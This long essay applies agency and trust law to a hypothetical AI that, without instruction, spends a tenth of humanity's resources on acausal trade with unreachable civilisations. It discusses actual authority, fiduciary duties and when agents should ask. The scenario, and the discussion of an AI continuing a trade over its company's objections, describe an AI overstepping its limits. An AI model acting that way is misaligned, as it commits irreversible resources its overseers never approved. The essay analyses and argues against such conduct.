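# Agency and trust law on unauthorised commitments, and what it implies for an AI trading on humanity's behalf

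## Acting for others, and trading with parties one can never contact

The law of agency governs people who act for others. A landowner going abroad, for example, can give a broker a power of attorney, a document that lets the broker sell the land. The broker's signature then commits the owner as fully as the owner's own would. Trust law governs people who hold property for others, such as a trustee who manages a fund for a child. Judges in both fields have long dealt with people who exceed their authority, such as a broker who sells the wrong field or a trustee who gives the fund away.

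Acausal trade is a much newer idea from decision theory, the study of rational choice. It is cooperation between parties who cannot affect or contact each other, each acting on a prediction of the other or on the similarity of their decisions. Agency and trust law become relevant if an AI system that manages resources for people concludes that it should spend some of them on such a trade. Almost no published work applies either body of law to that case, so anyone applying them has to argue by analogy.

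### Three parties

Agency involves a principal, an agent who acts for the principal, and an outsider with whom the agent deals. Lawyers usually call the outsider the third party, though "counterparty" is more natural when the dealing is a trade. Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency* describes the agent as in a sense an extension of the principal, able to change the principal's legal position by making a contract or disposing of the principal's property. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, calls the underlying idea attribution, meaning that a court treats the principal as having acted in person. Without attribution, agents would be little use, because outsiders would insist on dealing with the principal directly.

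Economists mostly use "agency problem" to mean the problem of getting an agent to make an effort. Rasmusen (2004) contrasts this with the lawyer's problem of deciding who bears the cost when an agent makes plenty of effort but misdirects it, for instance by ordering from a supplier after the principal has forbidden it. An AI that spends resources on a trade nobody asked for raises the lawyer's problem.

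A trust also has three positions. The trustee holds title to the property and manages it, the beneficiary is the person for whose benefit the trustee must manage it, and a recipient is anyone to whom the trustee passes it on. Trusts differ from agency in control, because a principal can give an agent orders, whereas a trustee, as Kleinberger notes, acts on the beneficiary's behalf without being subject to the beneficiary's control. The two roles can overlap. According to Singapore Law Watch, if the trust document gives the trustee a power to invest, the trustee acquires an agent's powers to that extent, and investments within that power bind the trust property and the beneficiary.

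### The power to bind and the right to use it

Kleinberger gives the example of Rachael, who owns a service station and promotes Sam to general manager. Managers of service stations ordinarily order batteries and tyres, but Rachael tells Sam to leave that ordering to her. Sam orders batteries anyway. Rachael has to pay the supplier, because the order was a normal one for a manager to place and the supplier did not know about her instruction. She also has a complaint against Sam for disobeying her.

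Sam had the power to bind Rachael but not the right to use it. An agent has the right only as far as the principal has granted it, and anyone with the right automatically has the power. But the power can extend further than the right, and an agent who uses it beyond that right both binds and wrongs the principal. Rachael owes the supplier the price, and separately, as Singapore Law Watch explains, a principal in her position can recover the loss from the agent.

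The outcome would be different if one of the mechanics had signed a contract to sell the whole station, because nobody would reasonably think a mechanic had that authority. Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority* states the general rule that acts beyond an agent's authority do not bind the principal and the third party to each other, unless the agent had apparent authority. The buyer would have a claim against the mechanic for wrongly representing that the authority existed, but none against Rachael unless she later adopted the deal.

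Kleinberger says that in such disputes we should ask whether the agent had the power to bind the principal in a particular transaction at a particular time, not whether the agent could do so in general. For example, did Sam have the power to bind Rachael when he placed that order? An AI may have the right to buy electricity for its principals without having the right to use it as it does later that day.

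### Cooperation without contact

Now take two people in separate rooms. Each can pick up a thousand dollars that lies in plain view, or decline it. Whoever declines gets nothing for doing so, but the other person then receives a million. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, used these figures to restate the prisoner's dilemma, the standard puzzle in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, and both do worse if both act that way. One player's winnings look like this:

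| | The other takes the thousand | The other declines |
|---|---|---|
| **You take the thousand** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **You decline** | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Whatever the other player does, taking the money pays a thousand more. But if the two players think almost exactly alike, and know it, the reasoning that leads one to decline will very probably lead the other to decline too. The likely outcomes are then a million each if both decline and a thousand each if both take the money. Evidential decision theorists, who rate an act by the results one should expect on learning that one has performed it, therefore recommend declining. The players don't need to be very alike for this advice to hold, because a thousand is so little beside a million. By Lewis's calculation, the evidential advice switches to declining once the player puts the average chance of a match above 50.05 per cent.

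Lewis himself would take the thousand, "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", because nothing the player does now will change whether the million is coming. This is the position of causal decision theory, which rates an act only by what it brings about. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating with a psychological twin is auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is a sign that the twin cooperates but does not cause the twin to do so. Opponents reply that people who follow causal advice in such cases end up poorer. Causal theorists grant this but answer that an odd enough set-up can reward irrational choices.

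Had the argument stayed with twins in separate rooms, it would have had few practical consequences, since people seldom meet their doubles. Leslie (1991) moved the double to another half of the universe, where a stone thrown here guarantees a stone thrown there, and called the relation "quasi-causing". The fullest development came in 2017 from Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Oesterheld starts from a game that the writer Douglas Hofstadter devised in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and may not confer. Anyone who replies "C" adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other nineteen, and anyone who replies "D" adds $5 to his or her own. If all reply "C" they get $38 apiece; if all reply "D" they get $5. A "C" costs its sender $5 and is worth up to $38 in what it indicates about the others, so on evidential reasoning it pays if it raises the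 chance of each other person's cooperating by more than about 13 percentage points. (When Hofstadter tried such a game on friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated.)

Oesterheld then observes that several well-supported theories in physics imply a universe far larger than the part we can see, or many universes. If so, there are probably a great many reasoning beings, some of whom think about such problems much as we do, which puts them and us in the position of Hofstadter's players. For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live in a world with little suffering left, where she can add either 1 unit to her own cause or 100 units to things that others elsewhere care about, such as art and science. Far away, in a world rich in art and full of misery, a lover of art faces the reverse choice. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to serve the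 other's values is evidence that the other is doing the same. Oesterheld concludes that all such cooperators should pursue a single weighted sum of everyone's values. Others now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) analyses the gains from it when the parties are uncertain about one another.

Two features of the scheme would surprise a commercial lawyer. First, the party that receives help need not be the one that returns it. One may have reason to benefit a civilisation that can do nothing in return, because one's choice is also correlated with the choices of others, who can help and whom one cannot reach. Second, the argument depends partly on the parties being unable to observe each other. In one of Oesterheld's variations, a postal worker whose predictions are almost perfect tells each player, before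 the reply is sent, that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. The player's own choice is then hardly evidence of what the others will do, and the ordinary evidential reason to cooperate disappears.

Trade by prediction works differently. The LessWrong wiki's page *Acausal trade* describes two agents who need not be alike. Each works out what the other wants and how it will behave, and cooperates because it expects the other to have foreseen its cooperation. They have no reputation to lose and no court to enforce the deal, but an agent that planned to back out at the last moment would gain nothing, because a good enough predictor would have foreseen that too. This leads to a regress, because to predict you I must predict your prediction of me, which depends on my prediction of you. Oesterheld cites 2014 work by Barasz and colleagues in which programs that know each other's source code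 can sometimes escape this regress. Humans have no such access to one another. Oesterheld notes that writers usually discuss this kind of trade only for superintelligent AIs, whereas he recommends cooperation through correlated decisions to people now.

Writers disagree about how sharply trade by prediction differs from cooperation by correlated decisions. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, hold that the two are typically different, since trade has the form "I do this for you if you do that for me", while cooperation by correlated decisions rests on my act being evidence about yours. A commenter on their piece doubts this, because an agent who relies on a correlation must check that it still holds when relied on, and that check looks much like the regress of mutual prediction. The distinction still seems worth keeping for legal purposes, because trade by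 prediction at least resembles a bargain, with a partner and terms, while cooperation by correlated decisions has no terms and perhaps no identifiable partner.

This reasoning is contestable, and no experiment could settle it. Oesterheld points out that if I cooperate with my copy and win, a causal theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so I should have defected. The balance of professional opinion doesn't favour Oesterheld either. He reports a 2014 survey by the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers that asked about Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a reliable predictor has put a million in a closed box only if it foresaw that the player would leave a visible thousand alone. About 30 per cent of philosophers would take the thousand and about 20 per cent would leave it, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take it. Lewis had argued that Newcomb's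 problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same problem.

Even someone who agrees with the evidential theorists may doubt that this gives much reason to trade with parties one can never contact. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) suggests that an agent's decisions plausibly correlate far more with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who do not. If so, giving something up for strangers is evidence mainly that like-minded agents are doing the same, which is a loss by the agent's own values.

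### An AI with 100 units

Suppose that an AI manages 100 units of resources for humanity, such as money, energy or computing time. Its instructions do not mention distant civilisations. By one of the two routes just described, it comes to believe that such civilisations exist and that some of them will advance human ends if it advances theirs. It spends 10 units on a project that they value but that is of no use to humans, and keeps 90 for ordinary purposes. It does this because it expects a net gain for human values, not because it is malfunctioning or serving itself. Nobody on Earth will ever observe whether the civilisations did anything in return.

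The case is hypothetical, but researchers already ask AI models about the puzzles behind it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) is about whether signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two models give the same answers to questions about decision theory, including one about a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. Two models answering at random would agree about 34 per cent of the time.

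Oesterheld warns that if the reasoning for compromise is wrong, an AI built to care directly about extraterrestrial values is much worse than one that has ours. He prefers an AI that reasons well about decisions and arrives at the compromise by itself, partly because it could stop if it found that nobody else was there. That may well be the safer design, but the AI would then make the decision to trade itself, possibly without any human ever having approved it.

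For the 10 units, we have to ask both whether humanity is bound and whether the AI has done wrong. As with Sam's batteries, the answer to one question can be yes while the other is no. An agent who makes an authorised purchase binds the principal and does no wrong, even if the purchase turns out badly. The mechanic did wrong by trying to sell the station, but the attempt bound nobody.

Someone who is bound to an ordinary counterparty can be sued. No distant civilisation will sue, so in the AI's case the first question has to be about attribution, meaning whether the spending counts as humanity's own act. If it does, people must let it stand and perhaps complete it. Otherwise, they may disown it, halt any unfinished part of the project and take back what they can. The second question concerns the AI's conduct toward the people it serves, and it would need an answer even if none of the spending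 could be recovered.

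## Whether the AI would be an agent, a trustee or neither

Whether the AI's spending binds humanity or wrongs it depends on what legal relationship, if any, the two are in. The standard American definition of agency is in section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). A Restatement summarises case law in numbered rules, which courts often follow although no legislature has enacted them. Under section 1.01, agency arises when one person, the principal, "manifests assent" that another person shall act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the other person agrees to do so. Kleinberger points out that there is no agency if any of these elements is missing.

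### The elements of agency

Courts judge assent by outward signs, not private intentions. Kleinberger illustrates this with Henry II, who exclaimed of the Archbishop of Canterbury, Thomas Becket, "Will nobody rid me of this troublesome cleric?" Four barons overheard him and killed Becket. Kleinberger counts them as the king's agents even if Henry never wanted Becket dead, because they could reasonably take his words as a request.

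A principal can appoint an agent by accident, but humanity hasn't appointed the AI even in that way. A company may have written the AI's instructions and a government may have approved them. The rest of the world's eight billion people have done nothing that the AI could reasonably read as appointing it. Under the American Law Institute's rules, several people can appoint one agent together, as coprincipals, only if each of them assents.

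Humanity could not be a single principal either. A principal must be a legal person, as DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (lead drafter), explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. Individuals, corporations and governments qualify because they can hold rights and incur obligations. Humanity as a whole has no bank account and cannot sue. Nobody has a general power to speak for it, whereas constitutions give officials the power to act for whole nations.

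It is easier to show that the AI acts on humanity's behalf. An agent must accept that the relationship is mainly meant to serve the principal's interests. A dry cleaner who cleans a student's suit benefits her but is not her agent, because each is performing a contract for their own reasons. An AI whose whole task is to manage resources for people looks more like an agent than the dry cleaner does.

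Control is harder to establish. The principal need not supervise every step but must at least have the right to set the goal. DeMott discusses *Batzel v. Smith*, a 2003 case in which a sponsor gave $8,000 to the operator of a website that published a damaging message about the plaintiff. The court held that the operator was not the sponsor's agent, because the sponsor had no right to control what the site published. Kleinberger cites an older case about a hospital patient who caught hepatitis from contaminated blood. To sue the supplier, he had to show that the hospital had bought the blood as his agent. He failed because nothing suggested that he had any control over the hospital. Most people are in roughly the same position as that patient, because the AI buys things for their good but they cannot tell it what to buy.

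The last element is the agent's consent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human, because people simply build it and launch it. This doesn't seem decisive to me, because the law tests an agent's consent objectively, as it does a principal's. A broker who puts up a "For Sale" sign after an owner asks for help has consented, whatever the broker was thinking, and an AI that starts managing the 100 units gives much the same outward sign. DeMott adds that even a child can be an agent, and can bind an adult to a contract that would not bind the child.

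The main obstacle to treating the AI as an agent is that section 1.01 requires an agent to be a person. An agent owes duties to the principal, who can sue if the agent breaches them. A computer program cannot owe such duties, though a child can, at least in principle.

Even if the AI were a person, there would also be a mismatch between who controls it and who it is meant to benefit. The company that runs the AI can rewrite its instructions or switch it off, but the intended beneficiary is humanity. Agency requires the agent to act on behalf of the person who controls it. In Kleinberger's example, a foreman on a building site can give the crew detailed orders, but the crew are not the foreman's agents because they have agreed to work for the construction company. A trust is usually the closer comparison when one party manages property for people who cannot direct how it is used.

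### The elements of a trust

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine-learning conference, points out that AI systems cannot hold property. The AI therefore could not take title as a trustee does, so somebody else must own the 100 units. Suppose the owner is the company that runs the AI. If there is a trust, the company is the trustee, and the AI is something it uses.

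A private trust also needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify, or nobody could enforce it. Humanity fits this requirement poorly, particularly if it includes people not yet born. Charitable trusts are the main exception, because they serve public purposes rather than named people and a public official such as an attorney general can enforce them. A fund for humanity would probably have to take this form, and its founders would have to spell out the purposes, since "the good of humanity" gives a court little to enforce.

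Humanity has little control over the AI, much like the beneficiary of a trust. Greenleaf Trust's *Trusts Agency and the Ability to Delegate* quotes the Restatement on trusts, according to which a beneficiary, unlike a principal, cannot fire or vote out the fiduciary. The beneficiary of a typical family trust also cannot sell their interest and leave. People who dislike what the AI does with the 100 units are in a similar position.

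### Obedience or judgement

Whether the AI is an agent or a trustee affects what it should do when people object. Under section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent must stay within its actual authority and follow all the principal's lawful instructions. A trustee must use independent judgement under the terms of the trust, and sometimes has to refuse what a beneficiary asks.

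*AI and trusteeship* (Brown, 2025) describes an English case from 1987 that shows how a trustee differs from an agent. Trustees held 999 of the 1,000 shares in a company that owned a hotel. One heir was entitled to 46/80 of the trustees' shares, and five other people were entitled to the rest. The heir asked the trustees to transfer his portion to him. The court refused because his portion would have been a controlling stake, which sells at a premium, so he would have received more than 46/80 of the value. The trustees had to treat all the beneficiaries fairly, which meant selling the shares on the open market. An agent working for that heir would have had to follow his instructions.

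Suppose that most living people hear about the AI's project for distant civilisations and demand that it stop. If the AI were their agent, it would have to stop, but a trustee could consider whether stopping was fair to beneficiaries who had no say, such as future generations, and might decide to carry on.

Whether the AI is called an agent or a trustee also changes what it means for its spending to bind humanity. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Taylor & Another v. Davis' Administratrix* (1884), two trustees had promised in writing to pay a retiring trustee's claims out of money that reached them as trustees. The Court distinguished trustees from agents on the ground that a trustee has no principal to commit, so a trustee's contract is the trustee's own. The Minnesota Supreme Court relied on this distinction in 1923 when considering an argument that someone who had run another's business was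 personally liable on the contracts he made.

Beneficiaries can still lose from a deal they did not make, because a trustee can have the power to spend the fund. If the AI were humanity's agent, someone could argue that humanity had promised to finish the project. If the AI were a trustee, humanity would have made no such promise, and the dispute would be about whether the 10 units had properly left the fund.

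### Software as a tool

The traditional view is that a program is neither an agent nor a trustee. DeMott compares it to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for American states, calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent", but its official commentary describes such a program as a machine and a tool of the person who uses it. Kleinberger calls a similar phrase in another uniform act "oxymoronic".

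The rule affects who is liable when a program malfunctions. If an employee injures someone while pursuing private business during working hours, which lawyers call a frolic, the employer may not be liable. DeMott says that a malfunctioning program is not like that employee, and that even if it does something neither its designer nor its user expected, the user is in the same position as if any other equipment had malfunctioned.

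Strictly speaking, then, a tool cannot exceed its authority, because it never had any. The 10 units count as spent by the company, as though its staff had placed the orders. We still have to ask whether the company had authority to spend humanity's resources in this way.

How long the rule will last is uncertain. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, observes that the Restatement qualifies its comment on computer programs with the words "at present", and that it cites one article in support of the comment and none of the earlier scholarship against it. Scherer, one of the critics Kolt cites, argues that agency law was always meant for intelligent agents with discretion, who may depart from what the principal expected or even ordered. That description fits a modern AI better than a simple tool such as a typewriter. Bellia, on the other side, argues that a relationship between a person and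 a bot with actual authority would be unrecognisable as one of principal and agent. Kolt suggests that the two views might be reconciled by treating agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous.

I think Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, gives the best reason to resist that compromise. If the AI is an agent and had neither actual nor apparent authority to spend the 10 units, the company may be able to disown the spending and point to the AI as the wrongdoer. But the AI has no assets to repay anyone with. This would happen more often the more independently an AI acts, so agency law would release the people behind it from liability in the cases where we most want someone to be responsible.

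### Using the rules without the status

One can learn from agency law without deciding that an AI is an agent. Kolt says he uses the law to analyse AI systems, and does not examine how it would apply to them directly. He considers a user who tells an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The example raises questions such as whether the AI must keep the user informed and whether it may hand part of the work to another AI. Lawyers have long asked such questions about human agents, and Kolt groups them under information, authority, loyalty and delegation. He is less optimistic about the traditional remedies, because financial penalties may not change how an AI pursues its goals, and people may be unable to monitor a system that acts very quickly or in ways they find hard to interpret.

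Desai and Riedl go further in separating the law's aims from its methods. They reject applying agency law directly, and instead treat it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers can try to satisfy by other means. For example, they find that computer science's theory of agents lacks the fiduciary duty of loyalty, and they want developers to include it when training systems to follow human values.

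They also place much trust in APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other. An AI cannot buy two pints of blueberries online unless the shop's system accepts the order, so the shop has a chance to prevent a mistake. Acausal trade largely lacks this safeguard. The distant civilisation has no system that could reject the order, and the local firms that supply the energy or computing time may see only an ordinary purchase. Any limits must come from the AI or the people who run it.

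The two articles disagree about whose interests an AI should serve. Kolt wants AI agents to be loyal to a broad range of social interests as well as to their users. Desai and Riedl reply that an AI trying to serve many stakeholders can become paralysed unless someone has decided whose preferences come first. This difficulty is most extreme for an AI that serves all of humanity, since some people would gladly spend 10 units on the chance of a better universe and others would think that absurd.

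### The case for and against AI fiduciaries

Some lawyers would nevertheless give the AI duties of its own. In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), Li proposes assigning fiduciary responsibilities to AI entities that can make decisions as humans do, including AI members of company boards. In *Trust Law and AI* (2024), Reyes thinks an AI should be able to serve as an acceptable trustee of an express trust, which is one set up deliberately. According to Brown, Reyes would have human "protectors" assist the AI and leave programming errors to contract remedies.

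Brown rejects these proposals and would confine AI to operational work, such as keeping records and analysing investments. One of his reasons is that English trustees may now delegate some of their functions, but only to legal persons who can bear responsibility, and an AI is not one. His other reason is that trusteeship depends on conscience and judgement. He cites a 1950 case in which the court accepted that trustees selling trust property may sometimes reasonably refuse the higher offer, and he worries that an AI would simply accept the highest one.

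The argument from judgement is the weaker of the two, because it depends on what AI can do at a given time. Brown considers the reasoning in the Torquay case beyond AI's current capabilities, but the premium on a controlling stake is standard finance, and a capable model could be told to look for unfairness between heirs. His worry about large numbers has some force in our example, where the AI gave up 10 units because a calculation favoured doing so.

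The lack of legal personality is a firmer obstacle, though a legislature could remove it. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, treats legal personality as a precondition for AI managers, whose owners could then contract for fiduciary duties. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that AI systems would be unfit to be legal agents even if they were legal persons. The companies that train, host and adapt a model all give it rules that can override what the user wants, so its loyalty is divided from the start. It could not be a subagent either, someone an agent appoints to do part of the work, because a subagent must be able to answer to the principal personally. The paper concludes that the service provider should be the agent and take full responsibility for what its AI does.

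### Duties on the people behind the AI

Much of the recent work on fiduciary duties reaches a similar result. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) places the duties on the developer. Some people, such as trustees, are fiduciaries because of their position, while others become fiduciaries because of how a relationship develops. Lange puts the developers of AI assistants in the second group. These developers have continuing discretion over matters central to users' welfare, and users cannot protect themselves and come to rely on the system over time. In Lange's view, the relationship is fiduciary because the developer has undertaken to act for users by designing an assistant that presents itself as being on their side.

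If different firms share control, Lange divides the duties according to what each firm controls. Whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, and whoever controls monitoring and intervention owes care and good faith. If one firm trained our AI to find acausal trade attractive and another let it spend without review, the first would have to answer for the objectives and the second for the lack of supervision.

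Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), gives more weight to the AI's own behaviour, arguing that an AI can create a fiduciary duty by what it tells people about itself and by the trust it wins. Marks places that duty on the deployer, the business that put the system in front of a vulnerable user, and argues that the business should not be able to escape it through standard terms of service. Forkast reported that a Stanford brief of August 2026, *Designing Loyalty*, also called for fiduciary duties on those who build and deploy AI agents.

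These arguments concern users, but most of humanity has never used the AI that holds the 100 units. Lange analyses the relationship between a developer and an individual user, and leaves conflicts between users for later work. Marks holds that the duties arise from a specific deployment, and that a corporation does not owe them to its users at large. It would be a stretch to say that a farmer who has never heard of the AI relies on it. A duty to her needs another basis, most obviously that somebody accepted the resources on terms that they were for everyone.

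### The best fit for the 100 units

In my view, the company that holds the 100 units is best compared to a trustee of a charitable fund, and the AI to an agent of the company. A trust suits people who should benefit from property but cannot direct its use, while the AI resembles an agent because the company can instruct it and stop it. Neither comparison is exact, because the company is a trustee in law only if someone has created a trust, and the AI is not legally an agent.

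One could instead compare the AI directly to a trustee for humanity, which would match its wide discretion, but a trustee may have good reason to refuse instructions. An AI that saw itself as a trustee could continue a trade over the company's objections because of a theory of rational choice that most specialists reject. It seems safer to ask it to obey. However, an obedient AI will also serve a company that is betraying humanity, at least where the company's instructions are lawful.

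The legal duties therefore fall on the company, and on the developer if it is a different firm and kept some control. The AI can have duties only in Desai and Riedl's sense, as a standard that its designers try to make it meet. We can still ask whether it acted within its mandate, loyally and with care, and the answers will help show whether the people responsible for it did their jobs properly.

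The company may also be at fault before the AI has spent anything. As Greenleaf Trust notes, a trustee generally may not delegate its discretionary functions to an agent, and on Brown's account of English law it certainly could not delegate them to a machine. Deciding whether to give up a tenth of humanity's resources for a return that nobody can observe is a discretionary function. If the company left that decision to the AI, it may have breached its duty even if the AI's reasoning was sound.

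## Actual authority when the mandate is silent

Suppose that the company holding the 100 units told its AI to "promote human values" and never mentioned distant civilisations. Sam plainly disobeyed Rachael, who had told him not to order the batteries. The AI received no such instruction and could argue that a promising trade was just what the company wanted. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the AI's actual authority, which is roughly what it could reasonably think it was allowed to do. The company again takes the role of principal, and the rules serve only as a standard for judging what the AI did.

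### Express and implied authority

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent acts with actual authority if the agent reasonably believes, at the time of acting, that the principal wishes the act. The belief must rest on the principal's "manifestations", which include words, conduct and the situation in which the principal has put the agent.

Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, divides actual authority into express authority, which covers what the principal directed, and implied authority, which covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives" (section 2.02). For example, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country has implied authority to buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not to sell a house.

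A court deciding whether an agent had actual authority starts with what the principal conveyed. A wish the principal kept private does not change the authority. The court then considers what the agent actually understood, because an agent who knew the principal would object cannot rely on words that happen to cover the act. That understanding must also have been reasonable when the agent acted. If the agent knew what the principal meant by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the court reads the phrase as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context, anything else the agent had notice of, and the agent's fiduciary duty to the principal.

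This test does not depend on how the act turns out. As Desai and Riedl note, a principal who grants wide discretion may regret it but is still bound by what the agent reasonably did. Likewise, an agent who exceeds their authority breaches the duty in section 8.09 to stay within it, even if the act makes a profit. So the AI could be right about distant civilisations and still have had no authority to trade with them.

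### An urgent delivery

Desai and Riedl illustrate implied authority with an office errand. At three in the afternoon you hand your assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. You say it is urgent and pick up the phone before she can ask anything. She chooses FedEx, which charges $150 for overnight delivery, over UPS at $100 and the US Postal Service at $75. Desai and Riedl think she probably had the authority to, because you didn't specify a carrier, the matter was urgent and FedEx is a common choice. If she paid out of her own pocket, you would have to reimburse her.

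If you had told her that any day next week would do, a reasonable assistant would pick a cheaper service, because the urgency that justified $150 would be gone. If she knows from years of working for you that "urgent" means "as cheaply as possible, so long as it arrives in time", she must follow your usage and may not pay double, although a temp on a first day could have. If she charters a plane for $6,000 because it is slightly more reliable than any courier, she serves your stated goal better than FedEx would, but nobody could reasonably think you had agreed to that.

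She has no authority at all to leave your document on the desk and spend $75 on sending a stranger's urgent parcel. She explains that assistants in other cities reason much as she does, so her generosity is evidence that they are doing favours for you, which together are worth more to you than one delivery. She is sincere, and you might come to agree with her about decision theory, but you could still say that you didn't ask her to do this.

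The AI's instruction was much vaguer than yours, and this is the best thing to be said for its position.

### Trade as a means to human values

The case for the AI is that it had implied authority, because the company named an end and left the means open, and nobody ruled out the trade. Principals often leave the means open on purpose. Kolt, drawing on DeMott, explains that a principal may believe the agent's training puts it in a better position to decide, or may be unable to foresee every contingency. Section 2.02 gives the agent authority for acts incidental to the principal's objectives. If the AI is right that 10 units given to distant civilisations will bring back more than 10 units' worth of what humans value, the trade is a means to the company's objective, just as petrol is a means to delivering a package.

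The weak point is the inference that an agent has authority to do something because it is a means to the principal's objective. Desai and Riedl cite the example of an AI that is supposed to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. Flying there is one way to get the ingredients, but if every effective means were authorised, the words "necessary or incidental" would exclude nothing, and vaguer instructions would give an agent more power. An AI with an objective as broad as human values could then do whatever it thought good.

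The trade is not necessary, because the company can promote human values in many ordinary ways. It also does not seem incidental, because managing resources for people does not normally involve giving some of those resources to another civilisation. By contrast, in *Castillo v. Case Farms*, a 1999 case that Desai and Riedl cite, the court held that authority to recruit workers for a chicken-processing plant in a remote place included authority to arrange their housing and transport. Anyone who brings workers to a remote place has to house them.

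Companies use AI because it finds means that people would not have thought of, and the doctrine leaves room for this. If the AI spent 10 units on developing a new kind of vaccine, the company would recognise the vaccine as something it had asked for, even if nobody there could follow the chemistry. But it would recognise the acausal trade as something it had asked for only after accepting a theory of rational choice that most people have never heard of and most specialists reject. The AI knows about this disagreement, and under section 2.02 it must interpret its instructions in light of everything it has notice of. So the better it knows the literature, the less reasonably it can believe that the company took the minority view for granted.

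Even proof that the minority is right would not give the AI actual authority, because section 2.01 concerns what the principal wishes, while the AI's defender argues from what would be good for the principal. Someone who has never considered a trade may have no wish about it, even if the trade would be good for them.

Even a much smaller acausal trade, of a hundredth of a unit, could fall outside the mandate because of its kind. Open Casebook has an example in which cost is hardly the issue. Paul asks Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller, who bullied Paul at school, slips in a clause that would send any claim Paul has about the bullying to private arbitration. Adam may agree to buy the books but not to that clause, because he can't infer from a request for books that Paul would give up a trial over something unrelated. The example resembles *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*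 (2018), in which the court held that a lawyer who handled tax and estate planning had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. The AI would have a better case if the company had given it a budget for speculative projects, because the company would then have less reason to object to a strange long shot.

### How much general words can authorise

It is a stretch to read "promote human values" as authority to commit a tenth of everything. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a statutory power to waive or modify student-aid rules in an emergency did not allow the government to forgive loans on a large scale. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion defended that result with examples of private agents. In one, reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mainly by law professors, a grocer tells a clerk to go to the orchard and buy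 apples for the store. If the grocer usually keeps 200 apples on hand, the clerk has no actual authority to buy 1,000, because the grocer would have been more explicit if she had wanted such an unusual purchase.

Barrett also imagines a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card for the weekend and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children on a trip to an amusement park. According to the news station KRDO, Barrett wrote that we would expect "much more clarity than a general instruction" from a parent willing to approve a trip that big. The babysitter is a close match for the AI because the trip does serve the parent's stated end, and the children may have had more fun there than anywhere else.

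These examples support the American major questions doctrine, under which officials who claim an extraordinary power from Congress must point to clear authority for it. An opinion in the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, quoted Barrett's remark that a reasonable interpreter would not expect Congress to hand a "big-time policy call" to another branch. Natelson (2026) calls the doctrine the "logical obverse" of incidental authority, because only minor powers can be included in a main grant without being mentioned, so a more important power must be mentioned.

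The doctrine is controversial. Three justices dissented in *Biden v. Nebraska*, and Natelson acknowledges that not every justice accepts the demand for clear authority. But one can accept the point about the apples without accepting the doctrine as a rule for reading statutes.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence in the tariff case gives a better reason for caution. In the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Recipe for a Republic* (2026), Gorsuch contrasts the separation of powers with private agency, where a principal whose agent oversteps can fix the problem for the future. The grocer can tell the clerk never to do it again, so she may need less protection from a generous reading of her words. The company could also forbid the AI's next trade, but by then the 10 units might be gone, with no seller to take the goods back. It seems right that an AI should need clearer permission the more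 it can spend before anyone notices.

The company could easily give clear permission by writing that the AI may spend up to 2 units a year on cooperation with civilisations it cannot contact. The AI would then have express authority from the company even if the theory behind the trade were wrong. However, a company in the position of a trustee might exceed its own powers by granting that authority. The company's conduct could also give the AI authority. If the AI had reported similar trades every year, and managers had read the reports and renewed its budget, the AI could reasonably infer that they approved.

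### When the agent should ask

An agent who is unsure what the principal wants can often ask. Kolt notes that an agent may in some circumstances have a duty to seek clarification, though asking takes the principal's time and so reduces the benefit of having an agent. The assistant with the document had a good excuse for not asking, because you were on the phone and the last collection was approaching. The AI has no such excuse, because nothing in the reasoning for acausal trade requires the company to decide so quickly, and asking takes almost no effort compared with the value of 10 units. If the AI could easily have asked and didn't, its claim to have reasonably believed that it had permission is much weaker.

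Desai and Riedl distinguish clarifying the scope of a task at the start from confirming an action just before taking it. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask permission before any significant or irreversible step. Desai and Riedl note that confirming every action would frustrate users, and they call for research into when each kind of question is worth asking. Both seem worth asking about the 10 units, because the sum is large and nobody can get it back.

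Kolt mentions another approach, training "humble" AI systems that remain uncertain about their principals' goals and are therefore more likely to ask. This might not help here, because the AI could be uncertain about what humans value yet quite sure that trade is the rational way to get more of it, and so see no reason to ask. A rule that depends on features of the act, such as its size or whether it can be reversed, would work even when the AI has no doubts.

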